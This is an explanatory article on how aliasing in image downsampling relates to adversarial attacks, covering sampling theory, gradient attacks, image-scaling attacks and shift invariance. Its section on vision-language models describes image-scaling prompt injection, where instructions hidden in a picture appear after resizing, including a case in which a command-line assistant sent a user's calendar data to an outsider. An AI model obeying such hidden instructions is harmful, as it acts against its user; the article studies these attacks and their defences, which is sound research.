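# Aliasing in neural network downsampling as a source of adversarial vulnerability

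## Sampling, aliasing and adversarial attacks: the background

A convolutional neural network is a program that learns from labelled examples to recognise what an image shows. Its early layers respond to small local features such as edges, and its later layers respond to parts and whole objects. The network repeatedly downsamples, reducing the height and width of the grids on which it computes, usually by half each time. Downsampling saves computation and lets later layers take in more of the image at once.

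Before downsampling an image, a long-standing rule in signal processing is to remove detail too fine for the smaller grid. Most image networks skip this step, so the fine detail reappears on the smaller grid as false coarse structure, an effect known as aliasing. These networks are much better known for their vulnerability to adversarial attacks, in which changes too small for people to notice can often make a network misclassify an image. Several researchers suspect that aliasing is part of the reason for this vulnerability.

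### How a network shrinks its feature maps

A colour image enters the network as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Each layer turns the grids it receives into new ones, called feature maps. Each value in a feature map measures how strongly some feature appears near the corresponding position in the image.

The main operation is convolution, in which a small grid of learned weights, the kernel (often three by three), slides across the map. At each position the network multiplies the weights by the values beneath them and adds up the products. It then usually applies a simple nonlinear function, the activation. The most common one, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero.

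The stride is the distance the kernel moves between outputs. A stride of one gives an output about as large as the input, and a stride of two halves the height and width, leaving a quarter as many values. Pooling layers shrink a map without learned weights. Max pooling keeps the largest value in each small window, and average pooling keeps the mean.

All of these layers split into the same two steps. A stride-two convolution amounts to an ordinary stride-one convolution that then discards every second point in each dimension, as Grabinski (2025), in *Multifaceted Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks and Novel Fourier Modules*, explains. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, writes max pooling with window $k$ and stride $s$ in the same form:

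$$\text{MaxPool}_{k,s} = \text{Subsample}_s \circ \text{Max}_k$$

Max pooling with stride $s$ is equivalent to taking the maximum over a window at every position, then keeping every $s$-th result. Average pooling is a blur with equal weights, followed by subsampling. Software normally skips computing the values it would discard, but the output is identical.

The split is useful because the subsampling step is always the same and only the operation before it varies. Average pooling always blurs a little, a strided convolution applies whatever filter its kernel learned in training, and max pooling is not a low-pass filter (one that weakens high frequencies and keeps low ones). The usual designs therefore don't guarantee a blur before subsampling. Azulay and Weiss made this point in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018), where they studied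 networks whose predictions change when an image moves by one pixel.

### The sampling theorem and the folding identity

The classical way to determine how much blur is enough is the sampling theorem, which Shannon (1949) stated for signals in time in *Communication in the Presence of Noise*. If a signal contains no frequencies above $W$ cycles per second, its values at points $1/(2W)$ seconds apart determine it completely. Intuitively, such a signal cannot change much in less than half a cycle of its fastest component. Shannon proved the theorem by showing that the samples are the Fourier coefficients of the signal's spectrum (how much of each frequency it contains). Because the spectrum is zero outside a known band, these coefficients determine it, and the spectrum in turn determines the signal.

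A wave sampled exactly twice per cycle can have every sample fall where it crosses zero, making it indistinguishable from a zero signal. The version of the sampling theorem that Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba (2022) use for periodic signals in *Aliasing is a Driver of Adversarial Attacks* therefore excludes this case. It states that sampling at rate $s$ represents the signal uniquely if and only if the signal has no component at frequency $s/2$ or above. Half the sampling rate is called the Nyquist limit. Smith (2007), in *Sampling Theory*, prefers this name to "Nyquist rate" because authors have used the latter in conflicting senses.

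In a network the data are samples already, and what matters is whether a smaller grid can still hold them. On a grid with one sample per position the limit is 1/2 cycle per position. Keeping every second sample lowers it to 1/4. The discrete Fourier transform makes it possible to say exactly what happens to everything above that. For a signal $x$ with $N$ samples, $N$ even, it is

$$X[k] = \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x[n]\, e^{-2\pi i k n/N},$$

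where index $k$ stands for a frequency of $k/N$ cycles per sample. A cosine at that frequency shows up at two indices, $k$ and $N-k$, because indices above $N/2$ stand for negative frequencies.

Now keep the even positions: $y[m] = x[2m]$, with $N/2$ samples. Its transform is a sum over even $n$ only,

$$Y[k] = \sum_{m=0}^{N/2-1} x[2m]\, e^{-2\pi i k m/(N/2)} = \sum_{n\ \text{even}} x[n]\, e^{-2\pi i k n/N}.$$

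The factor $(1+(-1)^n)/2$ equals one for even $n$ and zero for odd $n$, so inserting it allows the sum to run over all $n$ again. The alternating sign can also be written as $(-1)^n = e^{-2\pi i (N/2) n/N}$, which simply moves the frequency index up by $N/2$. The result is the folding identity:

$$Y[k] = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(X[k] + X[k+N/2]\right), \qquad k = 0, \dots, N/2-1.$$

Each frequency on the small grid is the average of two frequencies from the large one. *Downsampling Theorem (Aliasing Theorem)* (Smith, 2007) proves that, in general, subsampling by a factor $L$ averages $L$ frequencies. This can be pictured as cutting the spectrum into $L$ equal blocks and adding them up. *Alias Operator* (Smith, 2007) gives an example in which folding the list 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 in two gives 3, 5, 7. Folding 3, 5, 7, 0, 0, 0 gives the same result, so the input cannot be recovered from the output alone.

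Images fold along both axes, so a factor of two brings four terms together. For a map of $N$ by $M$ values,

$$Y[k,l] = \tfrac{1}{4}\left(X[k,l] + X[k+\tfrac{N}{2},l] + X[k,l+\tfrac{M}{2}] + X[k+\tfrac{N}{2},l+\tfrac{M}{2}]\right).$$

*Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks* (Arya, Agnihotri et al., 2025) gives the aliasing formula for any downsampling factor $d$, which has $d^2$ terms. To avoid aliasing, the feature map must have almost no frequency content outside the band that the new grid can represent before it is subsampled. For $d=2$, that band covers only a quarter of the frequency plane, and any content in the other three quarters folds into it.

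### Two examples with eight samples

Take two cosines, one completing an eighth of a cycle per position and the other three eighths:

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1/8 | 1 | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 | −1 | −0.71 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Frequency 3/8 | 1 | −0.71 | 0 | 0.71 | −1 | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 |

Both waves have the values 1, 0, −1, 0 at the even positions. The faster wave lies above the new limit of 1/4, and on the small grid it is identical to the slower wave. The folding identity gives the same result. The slow cosine has transform values of 4 at indices 1 and 7, and the fast one has values of 4 at indices 3 and 5. Since index 5 folds onto 1 and index 7 onto 3, both waves end up with values of 2 at indices 1 and 3. The difference between the two waves is nonzero only at the odd positions, so it disappears from the small grid.

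The second example is closer to an attack. It adds an alternating pattern of size $\varepsilon$ to a flat signal of brightness $c$, so the samples are $c+\varepsilon, c-\varepsilon, c+\varepsilon, c-\varepsilon$ and so on. The average brightness is still $c$. If only the even positions are kept, every remaining sample equals $c+\varepsilon$. Downsampling has turned the finest pattern the grid can carry into the coarsest, a uniform change in brightness.

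Two-wide max pooling gives the same output by a different route. Every window contains one raised and one lowered sample, and the maximum is always $c+\varepsilon$. Here the change happens in the maximum itself, before any subsampling, so a blur placed between the two steps comes too late for this particular pattern. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba accordingly count two sources of aliasing in max pooling, the nonlinear maximum and the stride. (Activations such as ReLU can also create new high frequencies.)

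A blur with weights [1, 2, 1]/4, applied to the original signal, removes the pattern completely. At a raised position it gives

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\left((c-\varepsilon) + 2(c+\varepsilon) + (c-\varepsilon)\right) = c,$$

and at a lowered position the $\varepsilon$ terms cancel in the same way. Two-wide average pooling removes it as well. Neither is a perfect filter, though. The [1, 2, 1]/4 blur multiplies a wave of frequency $f$ by $(1+\cos 2\pi f)/2$. That is zero for the alternating pattern, but about 0.15 for the wave of frequency 3/8, which therefore still aliases at 15% of its strength. Two-wide averaging lets through 38%. The blur also costs something: it takes 15% off the wave of frequency 1/8, which the small grid could have held without any trouble.

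Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba built an image version of the trick, a toy system that uses a strided convolution to measure how brightness changes from left to right. They added a high-frequency pattern of strength 16/255 (pixel values run from 0 to 255) that a viewer could not see, and the output changed drastically. The stride keeps only pixels in even rows and even columns, so the attacker needs to control only those and can use all the others to hide the change.

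Such examples are limited evidence about real networks, because a strided layer applies a learned kernel before subsampling. That kernel may block the pattern, as [1, 2, 1]/4 does. Training might equally produce a kernel that subtracts each sample from its neighbour. This doubles the pattern's amplitude, and subsampling then turns the pattern into a uniform shift of size $2\varepsilon$. Finding out which kind of kernel is typical requires examining trained networks.

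High frequencies in a deep feature map need not correspond to fine detail in the image. After three halvings of resolution, neighbouring positions in the map lie eight pixels apart in the image, so a pattern that alternates from one position to the next repeats only every sixteen pixels. Activation functions have also altered the signal by then. An attacker who wants to use aliasing in a deep layer may therefore have to add a perturbation that looks nothing like a checkerboard.

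### Attacks, budgets and adversarial training

An adversarial perturbation is a small change $\delta$ to an image $x$, chosen so that a network that classifies $x$ correctly misclassifies $x+\delta$. "Small" usually means within a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$. Under an $L_\infty$ budget, no pixel value may change by more than $\varepsilon$. Under an $L_2$ budget, the square root of the summed squared changes may not exceed $\varepsilon$, so the attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little.

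$L_\infty$ and $L_2$ budgets are not directly comparable. A common $L_\infty$ budget is 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32 colour images in ten classes. An attacker who changes each of the 3,072 values in such an image by the full 8/255 makes a change with an $L_2$ norm of about 1.74, more than three times the $L_2$ budget of 0.5 that researchers often use on the same images.

The choice of budget also affects how much aliasing could help an attacker. In the flat-signal example, an $L_\infty$ attacker gains nothing in raw size, because brightening every pixel by $\varepsilon$ was already allowed and gives the same output. An $L_2$ attacker does gain, because on a two-dimensional grid they can brighten only the one pixel in four that survives subsampling, which halves the norm. With two-by-two average pooling, they would have to brighten all four. This example is a single linear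 layer and real networks are more complicated, but it suggests keeping results for the two budgets separate.

To find a good perturbation, attackers usually follow the gradient of the loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, which measures how badly a network with weights $\theta$ does on image $x$ with true label $y$. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the simplest method, the Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM):

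$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right).$$

FGSM takes a single step that moves every pixel by the full $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss. If the loss were a linear function of the pixels, this would be the most damaging change within an $L_\infty$ budget of $\varepsilon$.

Goodfellow and colleagues also used the method to argue for an explanation of adversarial examples that does not involve aliasing. Suppose a model multiplies $n$ inputs by weights of average size $m$ and adds them up. Changing each input by $\varepsilon$, with the sign matched to its weight, moves the total by $\varepsilon m n$. With 3,072 inputs and $\varepsilon = 8/255$, that is about 96 times the average weight, so many invisible changes add up to a large one. As evidence, they attacked a shallow softmax classifier, which is essentially one layer of weighted sums and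 has no subsampling. FGSM with $\varepsilon = 0.25$ raised its error rate on images of handwritten digits to 99.9%. Adversarial examples therefore do not require aliasing, which can at most make networks that downsample more vulnerable.

Projected Gradient Descent (PGD) replaces the single large step with many small ones of size $\alpha$:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right).$$

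Here $S$ is the set of allowed perturbations, and the projection $\Pi$ brings the image back to the nearest point within the budget after each step. For an $L_\infty$ budget, this means clipping each pixel. The attack usually begins at a random point inside the budget, and the attacker may restart it several times. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on individual images and found that it reached very similar losses each time. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. That made PGD the standard test, though the conjecture is based on the networks they tried.

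Mądry and colleagues also gave adversarial training, that is, training on attacked images generated along the way, its usual formulation:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the images the attack produces. Their best CIFAR-10 network still classified 46% of images correctly under their strongest attacks. This share is called robust accuracy, while clean accuracy is measured on unmodified images. A network has native robustness if it has some robust accuracy without having been trained on attacked images.

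Adversarial training is slow because every PGD step needs its own gradient. Adversarial training methods typically lengthen training seven- to fifteen-fold, according to Grabinski, Jung and colleagues (2022) in *FrequencyLowCut Pooling*. Using FGSM for the inner attack takes far less computation, but it can lead to catastrophic overfitting, in which robustness to multi-step attacks suddenly collapses during training while accuracy against FGSM stays high. When Grabinski and colleagues trained a standard 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at a budget of 8/255, it ended up with 90.37% accuracy against FGSM, 0.16% against PGD and zero against the stronger AutoAttack. (Robust overfitting is a separate problem in which robustness on test images gradually declines late in adversarial training, including training with PGD.) Researchers disagree about why catastrophic overfitting happens, and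 aliasing is one proposed explanation.

Anyone who had tested that network only with FGSM would have thought it excellent. Its gradients no longer pointed towards the images that fool it, so a one-step attack failed to find them. This is gradient masking, in which a network seems robust because its gradients mislead the attack, although adversarial examples still exist. Any new layer that is claimed to improve robustness needs to be checked for it. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba argue that their anti-aliasing layers are safe from it because they are fully differentiable and behave identically in training and testing. These properties rule out some crude forms of masking, but the collapsed network was fully differentiable too, so the argument is weaker evidence than a test with several different attacks.

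AutoAttack is the usual test of that kind. Croce and Hein, in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), combined four attacks whose settings stay the same for every network. Two are versions of PGD with different loss functions. A third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the classification. The fourth, Square Attack, tries out changes and uses only the network's outputs, so misleading gradients do not affect it. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein found classifiers on which some of the attacks failed dramatically, but at least one always worked well. A defence that works against FGSM or a short run of PGD but fails against AutoAttack has probably made attacks harder to compute without making the network much more robust.

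### Three claims that need separate evidence

The case against careless downsampling consists of three claims: trained networks alias, attacks exploit the aliasing, and removing it makes networks harder to attack. These claims are easy to confuse, and evidence for one is often only weak evidence for the next.

The easiest claim to check is that networks alias. Because a stride without a fixed blur shows only that a network could alias, one has to measure how much of the signal in a trained network's feature maps lies above the new Nyquist limit just before subsampling, or how much the aliased part changes the output.

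It is harder to establish that attacks exploit aliasing, because aliasing and vulnerability can occur together for other reasons. Grabinski reports that adversarially trained networks alias less than standard ones. They may be robust partly because they alias less, or adversarial training may make networks less sensitive to fine detail in general, which also reduces aliasing. Better evidence would show that a perturbation causes errors through the frequencies that alias, and that it becomes less effective when those frequencies are prevented from aliasing.

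The most useful practical test of whether aliasing makes a network vulnerable is to remove the aliasing and attack the network again, but the result is not decisive. A low-pass filter also removes real detail and changes how the network trains, either of which could explain a gain in robustness. Gradient masking could also explain it, unless the gain survives attacks like those in AutoAttack. If robustness does not improve, aliasing may still have contributed to the original vulnerability, because an attacker who can no longer use it may do just as much damage through the network's other weaknesses, including the sum of many tiny changes that Goodfellow and colleagues described.

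## Attacks on image resizing before the network

The clearest case of harm from aliasing happens before the image reaches the network. Most image classifiers accept only one input size, such as 224 by 224 pixels for VGG networks or 299 by 299 for Inception V3. Photographs are usually much larger, so software shrinks them first. In an image-scaling attack, an attacker might alter a large picture of a cat so that it still looks like a cat at full size but becomes a picture of a dog when shrunk. The network then correctly classifies the smaller image as a dog.

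*Seeing is Not Believing* (2019), by Qixue Xiao and colleagues, demonstrated the attack on image services from Microsoft Azure, Aliyun, Baidu and Tencent, even though these services hide their resizing settings. An attacker has to know or guess the resizing algorithm and the target size, which each have only a few common choices, but doesn't need to know anything about the classifier. Quiring, Klein and colleagues point out in *Adversarial Preprocessing* (2020) that the attack would succeed even if the network were robust to adversarial examples, because the shrunken image can be a clear picture of the wrong class.

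### How a few pixels determine the small image

A resizing algorithm computes each output pixel as a weighted sum of the input pixels around the corresponding position. These weights form its kernel. The kernel moves $\beta$ input pixels from one output pixel to the next, where $\beta$ is the scaling factor, the ratio of the old width to the new one. If the kernel is narrower than $\beta$, it skips some input pixels.

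Nearest-neighbour scaling is the extreme case, since it copies one input pixel for each output pixel. Shrinking by $\beta$ in both directions therefore uses one pixel in $\beta^2$. At a factor of four, 6.25% of the pixels determine the whole result, and at a factor of ten only 1% do. For a kernel of width $\sigma$, Quiring and colleagues bound the share of pixels that matter by

$$r \le \frac{\sigma_h \sigma_v}{\beta_h \beta_v},$$

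where $h$ and $v$ stand for the horizontal and vertical directions. Bilinear scaling usually has a kernel two pixels wide, so it uses at most 25% of the pixels at a factor of four and 4% at a factor of ten. It can be worse than that. When the factor is an odd whole number, the kernel's centre normally falls exactly on a pixel and the neighbours get zero weight, so bilinear scaling just copies single pixels too.

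An attacker can control the small image by changing only the pixels of the large image that the resizing algorithm uses. If those pixels are sparse enough, a viewer will not notice the changes. Quiring and colleagues call this "targeted aliasing". The changed pixels lie on a regular grid with the same spacing as the samples, so they form a high-frequency pattern at full size, and subsampling folds that pattern onto the low frequencies that make up the small image.

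Whether a resizer is vulnerable depends mostly on whether its kernel grows with the scaling factor. Quiring and colleagues read the source code of three popular imaging libraries and found these kernel widths:

| Algorithm | OpenCV 4.1 | TensorFlow 1.14 | Pillow 6.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bilinear | 2 | 2 | 2β |
| Bicubic | 4 | 4 | 4β |
| Area | β | β | β |

### The vulnerable defaults of 2020

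Lohn (2020), in *Downscaling Attack and Defense*, found that TensorFlow and OpenCV were vulnerable with their default settings, while scikit-image applied antialiasing by default. Pillow, which PyTorch's image tools used, was harder to attack. Lohn attributed this to Pillow shrinking images in several steps, but the source code that Quiring and colleagues examined suggests that the widening kernel was the reason.

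To measure the attack's effect, Lohn resized 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, to 2,000 by 2,000 pixels and hid a different photograph in each, meant to appear when the image was shrunk to Inception's input size. TensorFlow's default bilinear method uses at most 9% of the pixels when shrinking by that factor, about 6.7. The table gives the share of images for which the network's top prediction matched the label of the visible or the hidden photograph.

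| Resizing | Images | Inception, visible | Inception, hidden | VGG16, visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Clean | 86.9% | 0.2% | 71.3% |
| Default | Attacked | 0.2% | 86.6% | 34.3% |
| Antialiased | Clean | 85.0% | 0.2% | 69.0% |
| Antialiased | Attacked | 82.1% | 0.3% | 67.7% |

With the default setting, Inception classified the hidden photographs about as well as it classified ordinary ones. VGG16 uses a smaller input, so it never recognised the hidden photographs, but stray pixels from them still halved its accuracy. Antialiasing stopped the attack on Inception almost completely. It lowered accuracy on clean images by about two percentage points, probably because of the blur, and it could make resizing large images orders of magnitude slower.

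### Preventing and detecting the attack

Area scaling replaces each block of pixels with its plain average. When an image is shrunk by a factor of four in each dimension, each input pixel contributes one sixteenth of an output pixel, whereas nearest-neighbour scaling copies a single input pixel. To shift an output pixel by a given amount, an attacker must therefore make changes across the block that add up to sixteen times that amount, and these are hard to hide.

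Quiring and colleagues tested this with attacks designed for area scaling. The attacks always produced the desired small image, but they largely overwrote the large one. The team measured the damage with the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which rises as two images become more alike, and counted anything above 25 decibels as a strong match. The attacked pictures averaged 8.6 or 6.7 decibels, depending on the attack. Letting the attacker pick the most suitable large picture for each hidden one raised the averages only to 16 and 12 decibels, and the hidden picture remained visible. Pillow's bilinear and bicubic methods also resisted attack well. In a study with 36 people, participants always spotted the standard attack on these methods but missed most attacks on OpenCV and TensorFlow at scaling factors above five.

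Area scaling leaves faint traces of the hidden picture, which sometimes cause the network to misclassify the image, though not as the class the attacker wanted. Quiring and colleagues therefore also proposed a filter that runs before a vulnerable resizer. It takes every pixel the resizer will use and replaces it with the median of its neighbours. The filter restored the original classification for at least 99.6% of attacked images.

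The median filter is a weaker defence than it first appeared, because an ordinary adversarial perturbation needs to shift medians only slightly, whereas replacing a whole picture means moving many of them a long way. Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2021), in *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, combined the two kinds of attack against a 50-layer network, shrinking images from 672 to 224 pixels across. The attacker saw only the network's final answers and could make up to 20,000 queries. Within a fixed $L_2$ budget, adjusted for image size, the attack succeeded on 53% of images when it targeted the network alone and on 90% when it also exploited the resizer. With the median filter in place, the combined attack still succeeded on 67%. Four of the five add-on defences they tried left a weakness of this kind. The exception was a filter that picks pixels at random, which on average gives every pixel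 the same weight, as area scaling does. They recommend using a robust resizer from the start.

As in the earlier flat-signal example, the gain applies to $L_2$ budgets. Nearest-neighbour, bilinear and area scaling all take averages with non-negative weights, so they cannot enlarge an $L_\infty$ perturbation.

Prevention doesn't reveal that anyone attempted an attack, which matters to someone checking a public dataset for tampering. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (Quiring, Müller and Rieck, 2023) compares two kinds of detector. One looks for regularly spaced peaks in the image's Fourier spectrum, at positions the defender can calculate from the two image sizes. The other works directly on the pixels, for example by comparing the image with a median-filtered copy.

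Spectral and pixel-based methods both detected attacks on whole images with at least 99% accuracy. When the attack altered only a small patch, accuracy fell to 90% for the best spectral method and 76% for the best pixel-based one. The spectral methods also failed against attackers who knew about them. By adding false peaks, these attackers cut one detector's accuracy on whole-image attacks from 100% to between 50% and 62%, while the hidden picture still had its intended effect in more than 97% of cases. Quiring and colleagues expect the pixel-based methods to resist such attackers better, because the hidden picture has to appear after shrinking, whatever else the attacker does. They recommend using both kinds of detection together, alongside prevention.

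### Vision-language models

Vision-language models, which take images and text and reply in text, have made the attack relevant again. Many accept large images but may not process them at full size. *Can't Find Waldo* (2026) reports that LLaVA-1.5 resizes aggressively, and that Pixtral and the Qwen models shrink or crop images that exceed their token budget, the amount of image data they can take in. The hidden content can now be a written instruction, which makes the attack a form of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in a model's input to make it act against its user's wishes.

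The best evidence that aliasing itself still makes deployed systems vulnerable is *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), by the security firm Trail of Bits. It describes successful attacks on several Google products, including Gemini's command-line tool, its web interface and Google Assistant, and on the AI agent service Genspark. In the command-line demonstration, an innocent-looking image led the system to send a user's calendar data to an outsider. The tool's settings approved such actions automatically, so resizing was only part of the problem. Trail of Bits had to identify each system's resizing algorithm and tailor the image to it, as one would expect if aliasing was responsible. The firm gives no success rates. It recommends limiting upload sizes instead of shrinking images, showing users exactly what the model receives, and requiring confirmation before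 sensitive actions.

Two later papers give success rates, but neither shows that aliasing caused the successes. In *Chameleon*, Zeeshan and Satti (2025) attacked Gemini 2.5 Flash with 20 images, adjusting each one in response to the model's answers. They counted an attempt as a success if the model did what the attacker intended. Their two search methods succeeded in 87 and 91 of 100 trials. The abstract instead gives a success rate of 84.5%, compared with 32.1% for attacks without feedback. They tested nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic shrinking but do not say whether the last two included antialiasing.

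The success rate stayed between 86% and 92% across shrinking methods, which is odd for an attack that should depend on which pixels the kernel weights most heavily. The success measure did not require the image to be harmless at full size, so some successes may have been ordinary adversarial examples that survived resizing. The changes were not especially small either, since the average distances the paper reports correspond to signal-to-noise ratios of about 21 and 23 decibels, below the 25 that Quiring and colleagues counted as a strong match.

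Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, used a stricter measure, counting an attack as successful only if the model failed to report the hidden text at 512 by 512 pixels but did report it after the image was shrunk. Across 300 images and four models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.5-Plus and Gemini 3 Flash), the average success rate was 58.75% for images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, 17.68% at 128 pixels across, 6.85% at 224 and 5.60% at 336. In a separate test with web-browsing agents, the images led to harmful actions in about 4% of runs, compared with about 2% for images generated by a simpler method.

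The researchers shrank the images with a Lanczos kernel, which suppresses aliasing well only if it widens with the scaling factor. They do not say whether theirs did. Their defence tests, on another model, are more informative. Area resampling left the attack's success rate at 67%, compared with 68% with no defence. If the text came from aliasing, area resampling should have removed most of it, provided it did the whole reduction, which the researchers do not specify. A Gaussian blur also made no real difference, but this is weaker evidence because the blur, with a standard deviation of one pixel, still passes about 93% of a wave's amplitude at the new Nyquist limit when the image shrinks eightfold.

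The hidden text in these images is more likely to be coarse structure that the model misses at full size because fine texture interferes. *SemVink* (2025) reports the same effect with optical illusions. Models missed the hidden content in a 1,024-pixel image but recognised it when the image was shrunk to 128 or 32 pixels. An antialiasing filter offers little protection because it is designed to preserve coarse structure. Zhao and colleagues built a detector that compares the text a model reads at full size with the text it reads in nine smaller versions. The detector cut the attack's success rate from 61.4% to 24.3%, and from 42.5% to 15.0% after the attackers had adapted to it once. It rejected none of the 110 clean images in the two tests.

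### Why the remedy does not carry over to networks

Defences against adversarial examples rarely work this well. Quiring and colleagues attribute their defence's success to the well-defined structure of image scaling. For a given pair of input and output sizes, a resizer applies the same known linear operation to every image. A defender can therefore calculate in advance how much each pixel contributes to the output and choose a kernel that makes them all contribute equally.

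No such calculation is possible for a strided layer inside a network, because the layer's kernel is learned and its input has already passed through nonlinear layers. This also makes the layer harder to attack, since attackers can change only the image. But resizing the image carefully does not change the subsampling inside the network.

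## One-pixel shifts and blur pooling

Much of the evidence that subsampling inside a network affects its answers comes from shifting images slightly, without any attacker. A network should give the same answer when an object moves one pixel to the right. Azulay and Weiss measured how often networks fail to do this. As a remedy, Zhang proposed blur pooling, which applies a small fixed blur just before subsampling.

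A one-pixel shift is not a small perturbation by the usual $L_\infty$ and $L_2$ measures. Next to a sharp edge, it can turn a nearly black pixel nearly white, a change far larger than a typical $L_\infty$ limit allows. Sensitivity to shifts can therefore show that aliasing changes a network's outputs, but not that an attacker can exploit aliasing by adding faint noise.

### How often a shift changes the answer

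In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss tested six pretrained networks on 1,000 random ImageNet photographs. In their crop test, they cut a random square from a photograph, resized it to the network's input size, and compared the network's output with its output for a square shifted one pixel diagonally. In their embedding test, they shrank the photograph until its shorter side was 100 pixels, placed it on a black 224-by-224-pixel background, and moved it by one pixel. In other versions, they used a background that blended into the photograph, or enlarged the photograph by one pixel instead of moving it.

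The table gives the share of images whose top prediction changed. PyTorch and Keras are software libraries that each supply their own trained versions of the same designs.

| Network | Crop | Black background |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 (PyTorch) | 6.2% | 18% |
| VGG16 (Keras) | 5% | 11% |
| ResNet-50 (PyTorch) | 6.1% | 20% |
| ResNet-50 (Keras) | 14% | 29% |
| DenseNet-121 (PyTorch) | 6.8% | 19% |

These rates are high given that nobody searched for a harmful shift. On the black background, the PyTorch networks' top-class probability moved by 6 to 9 percentage points on average, which suggests that many of the changed answers were not near-ties.

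People usually don't notice a one-pixel shift. In *Shift-tolerant Perceptual Similarity Metric*, Ghildyal and Liu (2022) showed 30 people pairs of images side by side and told them that one image might be shifted. Participants judged pairs with a one-pixel shift to be the same in 80.7% of responses, compared with 93.3% for identical pairs and 56.0% for pairs with a two-pixel shift.

Larger models and datasets have reduced the problem but not removed it. *Lost in Translation* (Shifman and Weiss, 2024) tested the effect of shifting the crop within 1,000 ImageNet images while keeping the main object in view. For DINOv2, a large pretrained image model, 97.6% of random one-pixel shifts left the predicted class unchanged, and on 93.5% of images an attacker could not change it with any one-pixel shift. For shifts of up to nine pixels, the figures were 95.9% and 84.2%. For OpenCLIP, which was trained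 on two billion captioned images, the nine-pixel figures were 90.5% and 65.3%.

DINOv2 and OpenCLIP are vision transformers, which cut the image into non-overlapping square patches before processing it. *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers* (2026) treats this patch grid as a separate source of aliasing. The effect can be large in small transformers. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) proposes a nearly shift-invariant design and reports that the unmodified network's ImageNet accuracy fell from 70.4% to 50.9% when an attacker chose the shift.

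Vision-language models also change their answers when an image shifts slightly. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) moved images sideways by up to 16 pixels, wrapping the pixels pushed off one edge around to the other. At least one of these shifts changed GPT-4o's answer on 19% of images and Gemini 2.0 Flash's on 17%. Aliasing may contribute, but harmless rewording of the question also changed many models' answers, so some of this instability probably has other causes.

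### Why subsampling breaks shift invariance

Write $F(X)$ for the feature map that a network computes from an image $X$, enlarged to the size of the image so that positions correspond. Zhang calls $F$ shift-equivariant if

$$\text{Shift}_{\Delta h,\Delta w}(F(X)) = F(\text{Shift}_{\Delta h,\Delta w}(X)) \quad \text{for all } (\Delta h,\Delta w),$$

so that moving the image moves the features by the same amount. $F$ is shift-invariant if

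$$F(X) = F(\text{Shift}_{\Delta h,\Delta w}(X)) \quad \text{for all } (\Delta h,\Delta w),$$

so that moving the image changes nothing. If either equation holds only when $\Delta h$ and $\Delta w$ are whole multiples of $N$, Zhang calls the property periodic-$N$.

Away from the image's edges, a stride-one convolution is shift-equivariant because it applies the same kernel everywhere. Activations and stride-one max pooling are too. Many classifiers end by averaging each feature map over all positions, which makes the output shift-invariant because a shift only rearranges the values being averaged. Without subsampling, such a network would therefore give the same output after a shift, whatever its learned weights.

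Subsampling by two keeps only the values at even positions. If the input moves by two positions, the layer keeps the same values and its output moves by one. If the input moves by one, the output consists of values that were previously discarded. The layer is therefore equivariant only to shifts by multiples of two (periodic-2 equivariance), and each further halving doubles the period. After five halvings, equivariance is guaranteed only for shifts by multiples of 32 pixels. Azulay and Weiss put the total subsampling factor of InceptionResNetV2 at 60, so exact invariance holds for only one in 3,600 translations. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) shows the same periodicity in practice, as accuracy recovers whenever the shift is a multiple of the pooling size.

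A network can still be invariant if its samples preserve enough information. Azulay and Weiss call a feature map $r$ shiftable if its values everywhere follow from the samples by interpolation:

$$r(x) = \sum_i B(x-x_i)\,r(x_i).$$

Here the $x_i$ are the positions kept and $B$ is a fixed interpolation function. By the sampling theorem, this equation holds when the map has no frequencies at or above the new Nyquist limit. Summing both sides over all $x$ shows that the total over the full map is a constant times the total over the samples. A shift does not change the full total, so it cannot change the sampled total either.

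In one dimension, the folding identity gives the sum over the downsampled map as $Y[0] = \tfrac{1}{2}(X[0] + X[N/2])$, where $X[0]$ is the sum over the full map and $X[N/2]$ measures the alternating pattern. Shifting the input by one position leaves $X[0]$ unchanged but reverses the sign of $X[N/2]$, so any change in the sum comes from that one aliased frequency.

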